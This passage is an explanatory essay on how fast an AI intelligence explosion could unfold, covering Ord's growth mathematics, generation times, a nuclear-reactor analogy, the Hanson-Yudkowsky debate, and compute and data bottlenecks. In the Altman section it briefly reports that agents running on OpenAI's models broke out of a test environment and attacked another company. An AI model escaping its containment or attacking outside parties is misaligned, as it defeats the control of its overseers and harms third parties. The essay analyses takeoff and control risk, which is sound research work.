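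This derivation holds compute fixed and assumes no human labour is left. The number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence does not, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this need not hold for other formulas. He replaces *kA*^*r* with any positive function *f*(*A*) and adds up the time needed for each small gain in capability. The total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*). Growth is singular if this integral is finite; otherwise capability never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

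For example, the integral is infinite when *f*(*A*) is *A* log(*A*). The logarithm of *A* then doubles at regular intervals, so *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Such growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

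Few functions fall between exponential and singular growth in this way, and Ord says he would regard them as little more than a footnote if real feedback loops ran continuously. But someone who considers only power laws can misread even a simple series of measurements. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. The power-law model implies that a singularity is coming, but there is none if the monthly rate just keeps rising by ten percentage points.

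### The time to go once around the loop

Real feedback loops run in steps. A company trains a model, uses it for research, and builds the results into the next model. Ord calls the time for one round the "generation time", and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Suppose capability starts at 2, and each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Capability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in four years. If the same rule ran continuously, as d*A*/d*t* = *A*², capability would reach infinity after six months. In the stepwise version it never does, because only a finite number of generations have passed by any date, and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for any generation time that stays above some positive minimum, even if it keeps shrinking.

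The doubling time in this example falls from more than seven months in the first year to about one month in the fourth, while the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore warns against treating the two as interchangeable and suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times. The distinction also matters for control, because people have a year between one system and the next, but in the fourth year of the example the next system is 1,807 times as capable as the last.

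Ord's main theorem gives two conditions that must both hold for singular growth in a stepwise loop. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without bound over successive rounds. He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Generation times can approach zero without infinitely many generations fitting into a finite time. If they are a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total has no limit. More than 12,000 generations finish in the first ten years, but the number finished by any given date is always finite. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Adding just one unit of capability per generation is then enough to reach infinity.

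In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave an example of how a loop can fail the other condition. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the program faster. Suppose an optimising compiler improves its own code and becomes 20% faster, which gives it time to find a few more improvements. If each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the second round brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the gain never exceeds 25%. Faster rounds would make the compiler approach that limit sooner but would not raise it.

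### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computing speed had been doubling roughly every two years, a version of the trend known as Moore's law. Solomonoff supposed that AI could take over the research that kept the trend going. Each time computers became twice as fast, the AIs doing the research would also work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the later ones take one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, after which computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

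Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and test new chips. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before. The fifth also takes three months, so computing speed is 32 times its starting level at year four. After that it doubles four times a year, growing 16-fold every year.

| Years since the start | Doubling every two years | Halving times, no floor | Halving times, three-month floor |
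|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 times | Infinite | 32 times |
| 6 | 8 times | – | 8,192 times |
| 8 | 16 times | – | About 2.1 million times |

The floor removes the singularity, but the process is still extremely fast, and its speed depends heavily on the floor's length. Speed eventually doubles every year if the floor is one year, and every month if it is one month. Neither case is singular, so the floor's length is more informative about a takeoff than whether growth is singular. Starting the whole process a year later would not change its final speed, though slowing particular stages might have other effects.

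The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that Solomonoff's machines did not need to improve so steeply to reach a singularity. In the model, one still occurs if the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast. If they are only 10 and 100 times as fast, the generation times shrink too slowly. The model leaves out important obstacles in both cases. Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money to keep going, and computer speed has physical limits.

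### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could make generation times arbitrarily short. The loops that might improve AI have very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, while improving pretraining, the main stage of training a model, could take months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But scaffolds contribute only a little to an AI's research ability, so he expects this loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

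From these limits he derives a sequence he finds quite plausible. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, capability grows exponentially again, now at machine speed. Finally, it reaches a ceiling and levels off.

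In Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor, the acceleration lasts about four years, and then the machine-speed phase begins. If computers could never exceed a million times their original speed, growth would have to end before year eight, and most of the gain would come after the acceleration. An observer who watched only for rising growth rates might think the danger had passed when growth settled at 16-fold a year.

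The sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by the same proportion. If each added only a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly instead of exponentially during the machine-speed phase. The ceiling might also come much earlier than people imagine. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computation, the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack the information needed for some skills. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* finds that physical limits on heat and communication can rule out a singularity if the returns to higher capability also diminish. A process that stops early might never become a takeoff, but the mathematics doesn't determine where it would stop.

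### Singularities that depend on the measure

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the shape of its growth curve depends partly on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength, as measured by the odds of winning.

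The choice of scale can therefore determine whether growth is faster than exponential. It has less effect on whether growth is singular, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. Ord's warning is about pairs of measures, only one of which has an upper limit. Suppose an AI gets 90% of its tasks right, then 99%, and finally 100%. Its average number of tasks per mistake rises from about ten to about a hundred, and then to infinity. Tasks per mistake has a singularity, but accuracy only reaches its limit of 100%, when the AI stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks.

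This affects one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a system can complete about half the time. Ord points out that this horizon could become infinite if a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. A score with a maximum can also hide growth, because a system that already gets everything right cannot score higher.

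Ord compares such cases to the early mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre remained when they chose better coordinates.

Better measurements would still leave some uncertainty, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of *f*(*A*), and measurements cover only part of it. Returns that look explosive for a while may later weaken, and weak ones may strengthen. Ord therefore treats a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but not proof.

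### Why operators can control a reactor

Nuclear physicists also use the term "generation time" for the chain reaction to which Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, defines it as the time that neutrons from one generation take to cause the fissions that produce the next generation. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and the reaction grows when this number is above 1.

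Most neutrons come out almost immediately. In the handbook's example, a generation of these "prompt" neutrons takes about 50 millionths of a second. The rest come out later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. These delayed neutrons make up only 0.65% of the total for uranium-235, and the fragments' half-lives range from 0.23 to 55.6 seconds, according to DOE's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels*. The average delayed generation takes 12.5 seconds. In *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, this small share raises the overall average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times the prompt figure.

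If a reactor's multiplication factor is 1.001, each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last. With prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would go through 20,000 generations a second, and its power would rise almost 500-million-fold in the first second. Delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, so the power takes nearly a minute to double and an operator has time to push in a control rod. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* concludes that nobody could control a reactor without delayed neutrons.

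Delayed neutrons control how fast the reaction grows only while the multiplication factor exceeds 1 by less than about 0.7%, according to a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beyond that, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without them, and the reaction speeds up enormously. For plutonium-239, only 0.2% of the neutrons are delayed, so the safe margin is less than a third as wide as for uranium-235.

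### Checking the figures for Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example in a 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in steps from a pile of graphite and uranium. The radiation rose and levelled off after each early step, but after the last one it kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted. Yudkowsky gave the multiplication factor as 1.0006 and said that the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes during a 28-minute run. He argued that a factor of 1.0006 behaves completely differently from one of 0.9994, although the numbers are almost the same.

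His figures are consistent with each other and roughly agree with the physics. Fourteen doublings give a 16,384-fold increase, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives about 16,000. Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, so this is not independent confirmation. At the handbook's average generation time, a factor of 1.0006 doubles the intensity about every 94 seconds, which is reasonably close to two minutes given that the handbook's example is a different reactor. With only prompt neutrons and the handbook's prompt generation time, the intensity would have doubled about 17 times a second.

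The pile therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a small change can turn a reaction that levels off into one that runs away. It also shows that a runaway process can be slow enough to control by hand. Yudkowsky's post mentions that some neutrons are delayed, but not how much the delay slows the reaction. Fermi took the pile less than a tenth of the way from the point where the reaction sustains itself to the point where prompt neutrons alone can sustain it.

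Yudkowsky himself called the analogy between a nuclear pile and self-improving AI inexact. Neutrons multiply without changing the pile's multiplication factor, which depends on the bricks and control rods, but an AI that gets better at research may change its own factor. Fermi also understood the reaction well enough to predict which step would start it, and nobody understands AI research well enough to make a similar prediction.

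Delayed neutrons limit the speed of a reactor only while the reaction needs them. Similarly, slow steps in AI development, such as training a large model or building a chip factory, limit the speed of a takeoff only if AI can't keep improving without them. If the fastest loops soon stall on their own, as Ord expects, the slow steps will continue to limit the speed. But if improvements in software could sustain the process by themselves, delays in building hardware would no longer prevent a fast takeoff.

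*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar multiplication factor for AI research as the strength of the feedback that reaches the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the factor is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Research can still progress quickly when the factor is below 1, for example because companies spend more money, or slowly when it is above 1. Several laboratories can together exceed 1 even if each is below 1 alone, because they learn from one another's improvements.

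In Burtsev's model, an improvement takes time before it helps to produce the next one, and this delay limits how fast its effects can grow. With a factor of 2 and a delay of six months, the effects can't double in less than six months, however many researchers and computers a company adds. Halving the delay halves this minimum doubling time.

### Finite growth can still be a hard takeoff

Burtsev also simulated the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence in a model that can't produce a singularity, because capability has a fixed ceiling and the feedback always takes six months. The model still produced both very soft and very hard takeoffs, depending on the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research. With no feedback, the passage takes 72 years. With progressively stronger feedback, it takes about 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and 0.45 years. Burtsev marked the two levels at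 arbitrary points on the capability scale. The times are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the feedback strengths he assumed.

The shortest passage from human level to superintelligence takes less time than the six-month delay. Throughout it, the speed of research depends on the AI of six months earlier, which was still below human level, so AI can become superintelligent before any human-level system's work has affected the research. A minimum generation time therefore doesn't guarantee people even one full generation to study a human-level system before a superintelligent one arrives.

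A ceiling doesn't guarantee a soft takeoff either. As *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out, a bullet has a maximum speed but can still go through skin. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from a much milder case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increases. The curve keeps its shape and has no singularity, but every year brings a decade of progress at the old rate.

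## What could keep the takeoff soft without anyone steering it?

Neither a ceiling on capability nor a minimum generation time guarantees a soft takeoff. Anyone who expects a soft takeoff without steering therefore has to identify what would keep progress at a human pace, and explain why it would still do so once AI does most of the research.

### Thousands of small insights

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that tools often improve one another, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the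 growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved it. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. When projects depend on one another's work and ideas spread between them, nobody gets far ahead. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread with smaller gaps between winners and losers than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had become harder to keep from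 others.

Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over even though Engelbart had not. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees, and no other species could copy the improvement. He attributed the difference partly to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. Engelbart's inventions did not improve his team's brains, whereas a self-improving AI would use its gains to improve itself further. He added that competitors with very different designs would find it harder to share standards, and that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build on their past successes any more than human tool teams do.

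The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a gain can stay local, but software is much easier to copy than a brain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a May 2026 analysis that puts freely downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones. That supports Hanson for now, but whether a four-month lag prevents domination depends on how fast capability grows. A leader four months ahead is 1.26 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

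A single company might also produce the thousands of small insights itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If one researcher's daily work takes roughly 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes AI as good as top researchers and no more expensive to run than today's systems. Such a company would depend less on outside inventors, though it might still need outside users to find out what works.

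Hanson's argument is mainly about who gets ahead, not how fast everyone moves. Even if a dozen companies copied one another so promptly that none dominated, the takeoff could still be too fast for any government to keep up with.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues for gradual progress on the grounds that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it, and before that, one slightly worse still. People will use these weaker systems because they are already useful. By the time the strong one arrives, its predecessors will have sped up research and made many of the easier improvements, so it will add only a little to an already steep trend.

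The chimpanzee comparison looks like a counterexample, since a modest biological change had enormous effects. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could improve quickly once selection began to favour them. AI developers are already trying to improve their systems at valuable work, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain. The reply is less reassuring about abilities that developers don't know how to measure, because they may not try to improve those until one turns out to matter.

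Christiano expects growth in a continuous takeoff to be roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and so on. This passes his test for a slow takeoff, but output reaches eight times its starting level after seven years, and all the remaining doublings fall in the eighth year. Real limits would stop this growth at some point, but people would have much less time to respond near the end than at the beginning.

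Continuity gives people warning and a chance to practise on weaker systems, but it makes the takeoff soft only if something else also limits the speed.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad offers several candidates for that limit. He is arguing against very strong claims about growth, such as one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not evidence that the growth will last. For example, a famous model from 1960 extrapolated past growth to predict that world population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

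Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of the semiconductor research behind Moore's law fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

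The fall in research productivity is a good reason to doubt that AI would always find research easy. But a self-improving AI also adds to the research effort, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. If Moore's law doubled the number of transistors every two years, an eighteenfold fall in productivity over 43 years means that each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the last to keep the same pace. Human institutions struggle to sustain that growth indefinitely. If each doubling also doubled the number of AIs doing research, as in the simplest models of self-improvement, research effort would grow by far more than the 14% needed.

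AI software seems to need a larger increase in research effort for each doubling. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of the ratio λ/β from Jones's model that range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. This ratio is above 1 whenever the returns parameter *r* is. At these values, each doubling of software quality requires about 44% to 78% more research effort to keep the same pace. Fully automated research could supply that increase if each doubling of quality doubled the research workforce.

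However, the uncertainty is large enough that Thorstad's conclusion could still be right. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, and the third starts at 1.07. The data also come from years in which companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some gains attributed to better software may have depended on better hardware, and returns could be lower if hardware were held fixed. These estimates weaken the objection that diminishing returns must stop the acceleration, but they don't show that it would happen.

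### How much intelligence does computing power buy?

Thorstad also objects that huge increases in computing power produce modest increases in ability. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and he challenges anyone who believes this to explain what it means.

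Thorstad's chess and Go examples are weaker than they look, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. More importantly, he wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially at a consistent rate, and METR has since published its time horizon measure. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

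*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and one of the estimates it cites is that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective training compute grow roughly 12- to 15-fold a year. By this rough comparison, a horizon that doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, grew much more slowly than its inputs, as Thorstad would expect, but still exponentially. If it doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold a year and no longer lags behind them, though data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

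Time horizons don't measure intelligence, but a runaway loop can happen without general intelligence growing in proportion to computing power, as long as AI gets better at AI research faster than the research gets harder.

### Bottlenecks that move

Thorstad also argues that a process can run no faster than its slowest necessary part. If 90% of an algorithm could be made arbitrarily fast but the rest could not be sped up, the whole algorithm could become at most ten times as fast. The same reasoning applies to research if AI does 90% of the work and people still take as long to do the rest.

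Even so, a tenfold limit would not make a takeoff soft, as Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up shows. The limit may also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI technology that, as it improves, gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If each doubling of the technology halved that share, the tenfold limit would become twentyfold and then fortyfold.

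Some bottlenecks could hold for longer. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, then even reducing one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Progress comes in a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other algorithm. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making existing models run faster. They expect it to help less with new neural network designs, which take many resources to test.

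A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this by letting models produce their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. In biology, feedback from the real world is often slower and more expensive. AI research is closer to coding than to biology, so a shortage of data might slow AI's effects on medicine for years without slowing the loop that improves AI.

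Physical limits are the last of Thorstad's objections. The transistors in the best circuits are about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating the circuit, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect hardware growth to slow eventually. They are weaker reasons to expect software progress to slow in the next few years, because software can improve while running on chips that companies already own.

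Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but he doubts that growth can continue through many orders of magnitude. Both points are compatible with a hard takeoff, because a system could develop faster than human institutions can respond long before it was as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

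### The experiment bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests involve training models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a year and that one idea in twenty works. It gets five improvements a year. Ten times as many researchers will produce ten times as many ideas, but the laboratory can still test only 100 of them, so it still gets five improvements unless the researchers get better at choosing which ideas to test. If one in five of the ideas they choose works, it gets twenty. However well they choose, they can't get more than 100 successful experiments a year without more computing power or tests that use less of it.

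Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a fixed supply of computing power. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits how much the other can contribute, and at zero, adding more of one achieves nothing without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, AI that replaces human researchers can set off explosive growth, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI, a condition they find fairly implausible.

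Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by measuring how strongly the ratio of computing power to staff responded to the ratio of wages to computing prices at four companies that develop frontier AI: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a company that could easily replace researchers with computing power should have bought far more computing power per employee.

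In their baseline model, any computing power is as good as any other, and σ is estimated at 2.58. The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, so cheaper chips don't necessarily mean cheaper experiments. More efficient algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the cost of a given experiment and increase the power of the frontier model a company can train by the same factor. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

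| Data used | σ if any computing power will do | σ if experiments must be near frontier size |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Data from the same companies therefore supports a software intelligence explosion under one assumption and counts against it under the other. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but the baseline estimate in the last row is below 1, in the range where computing power becomes the bottleneck.

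The data are also thin. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of the computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates are based on different definitions of research, and a wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed over time, their estimate for frontier-sized experiments could be badly wrong. Both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which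 calls their findings inconclusive.

People who doubt the bottleneck expect AI to need fewer or smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand tests in place of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this speeds up progress but doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments is still limited. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests, or find improvements that need no tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that in some situations AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. However, some improvements hardly show up in small tests. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, gives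 large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little.

A laboratory could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. They admit that this would be expensive, so they propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

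Training time could also slow progress, however much computing power is available. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which sets a minimum time between generations if each new system needs a full run. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter.

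### Chips and electricity

If research does need ever more computing power, its speed depends on factories and power stations. Thorstad thinks it implausible that mining the materials, building the plants, making the equipment and supplying the electricity could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chan and colleagues likewise say that developers can use new software almost immediately, while hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A better chip design can't speed up AI research until somebody has made and installed the chips.

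The limited supply of computing power is probably the most reliable natural brake, but it doesn't stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If AI research could expand no faster than this, the research effort would still double every seven months. They expect that shortages of electricity or capital, or the size of the economy, may eventually slow the growth in computing power. Better AI speeds that growth by earning money that companies spend on more chips, though they expect this larger feedback loop to be slower than the software one.

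The time it takes to build factories and power stations keeps a takeoff soft only if AI progress is limited by the computing power available for experiments. If it isn't, the first signs of trouble might come from a company that has bought no new hardware.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known recent claim that the transition is gradual. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the world so far seemed much less weird than it should. He expected people to treat astonishing achievements as routine and then to demand them as a minimum. For people living through it, he wrote, "the singularity happens bit by bit". He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

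Altman's essay describes several things that would speed up a takeoff and hardly anything that would slow one down. AI tools help scientists build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. Robots might one day run mines and factories and build more robots, and he wrote that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different". He expected technological progress to keep accelerating, so his case for a gentle takeoff depends on people adapting rather than on progress staying slow.

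Altman's evidence that people will adapt is that they got used to AI quickly and found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution. But that revolution took generations, and the early part of an accelerating process is a poor guide to the rest. Halfway through the eight-year sequence of shortening doublings, for example, output has only doubled. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called the present "the calm before the storm" and objected that people can't adapt to a competitor that is sufficiently more capable than they are. Altman also proposed making superintelligence cheap and widely available only after solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. His essay gives no reason to think that the process will leave enough time to solve it.

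Ordinary life may be an especially bad place to look for warning signs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is good evidence that AI spreads through the economy slowly, which might soften its effects on most people, but it is weak evidence about the speed of research inside an AI company.

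In July 2026, days after agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Altman told an interviewer, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman's version begins while people are still in control and life seems normal, so every new ability can count as another sign of it. A takeoff that stays soft and one that later turns hard would both start that way. Altman later supported pacing AI development, which would hardly be necessary if he could rely on the takeoff to stay soft by itself.

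## Is the feedback loop already strong enough to sustain itself?

Altman's claim that the takeoff has started could mean only that AI now helps to build better AI, which hardly anyone disputes. A software intelligence explosion would also require progress to keep accelerating while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI companies keep adding both, so nobody can tell directly from past progress whether the loop sustains itself. Researchers have to infer it from models of the research process and from the figures that companies choose to publish. The best current estimates suggest that the loop does not sustain itself yet but is getting stronger. They don't settle whether it will sustain itself once AI does most of the research.

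### Returns after full automation

Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI can do every task in AI software research. In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the six, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows because each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and there are only twice as many AIs to write them. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one, and software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

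Eth and Davidson measure the strength of the feedback loop by the returns to software research, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated it for several fields by comparing efficiency gains with the number of researchers. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of these fields to frontier AI, the central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other four were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson base their view that growth would be faster than exponential on these figures, though the range for image recognition includes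 returns below 1.

### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Using a single number for returns assumes that all research labour is interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, objects to this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

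Tadepalli's model therefore has two measures of AI progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task. More work on one task can only partly make up for less work on another, so a laboratory with a thousand times as much code still needs somebody to decide which experiments to run.

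Suppose AI can do half of a laboratory's research tasks and runs so cheaply that its labour is unlimited. All the human researchers move to the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, the laboratory does at most about six times as much research as its people could do alone. Because human labour on the remaining tasks is scarce, that limit can rise only if AI learns to do more of them, however cheap it becomes.

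Suppose AI can do nearly every task, but the laboratory has only enough compute to run as much AI labour as its human staff supply. People and AI together then do at most twice as much research as the people alone. Teaching AI the last few tasks doesn't help, since the same AI labour would be spread over more of them. The laboratory needs more AI workers, and with a fixed amount of compute it can run more of them only if each one uses less.

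Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns likewise count doublings of the limit set by human-only tasks. That limit is about sixfold in the example with half the tasks automated. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates. AI never has to automate research completely, as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

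### How Tadepalli estimated the returns

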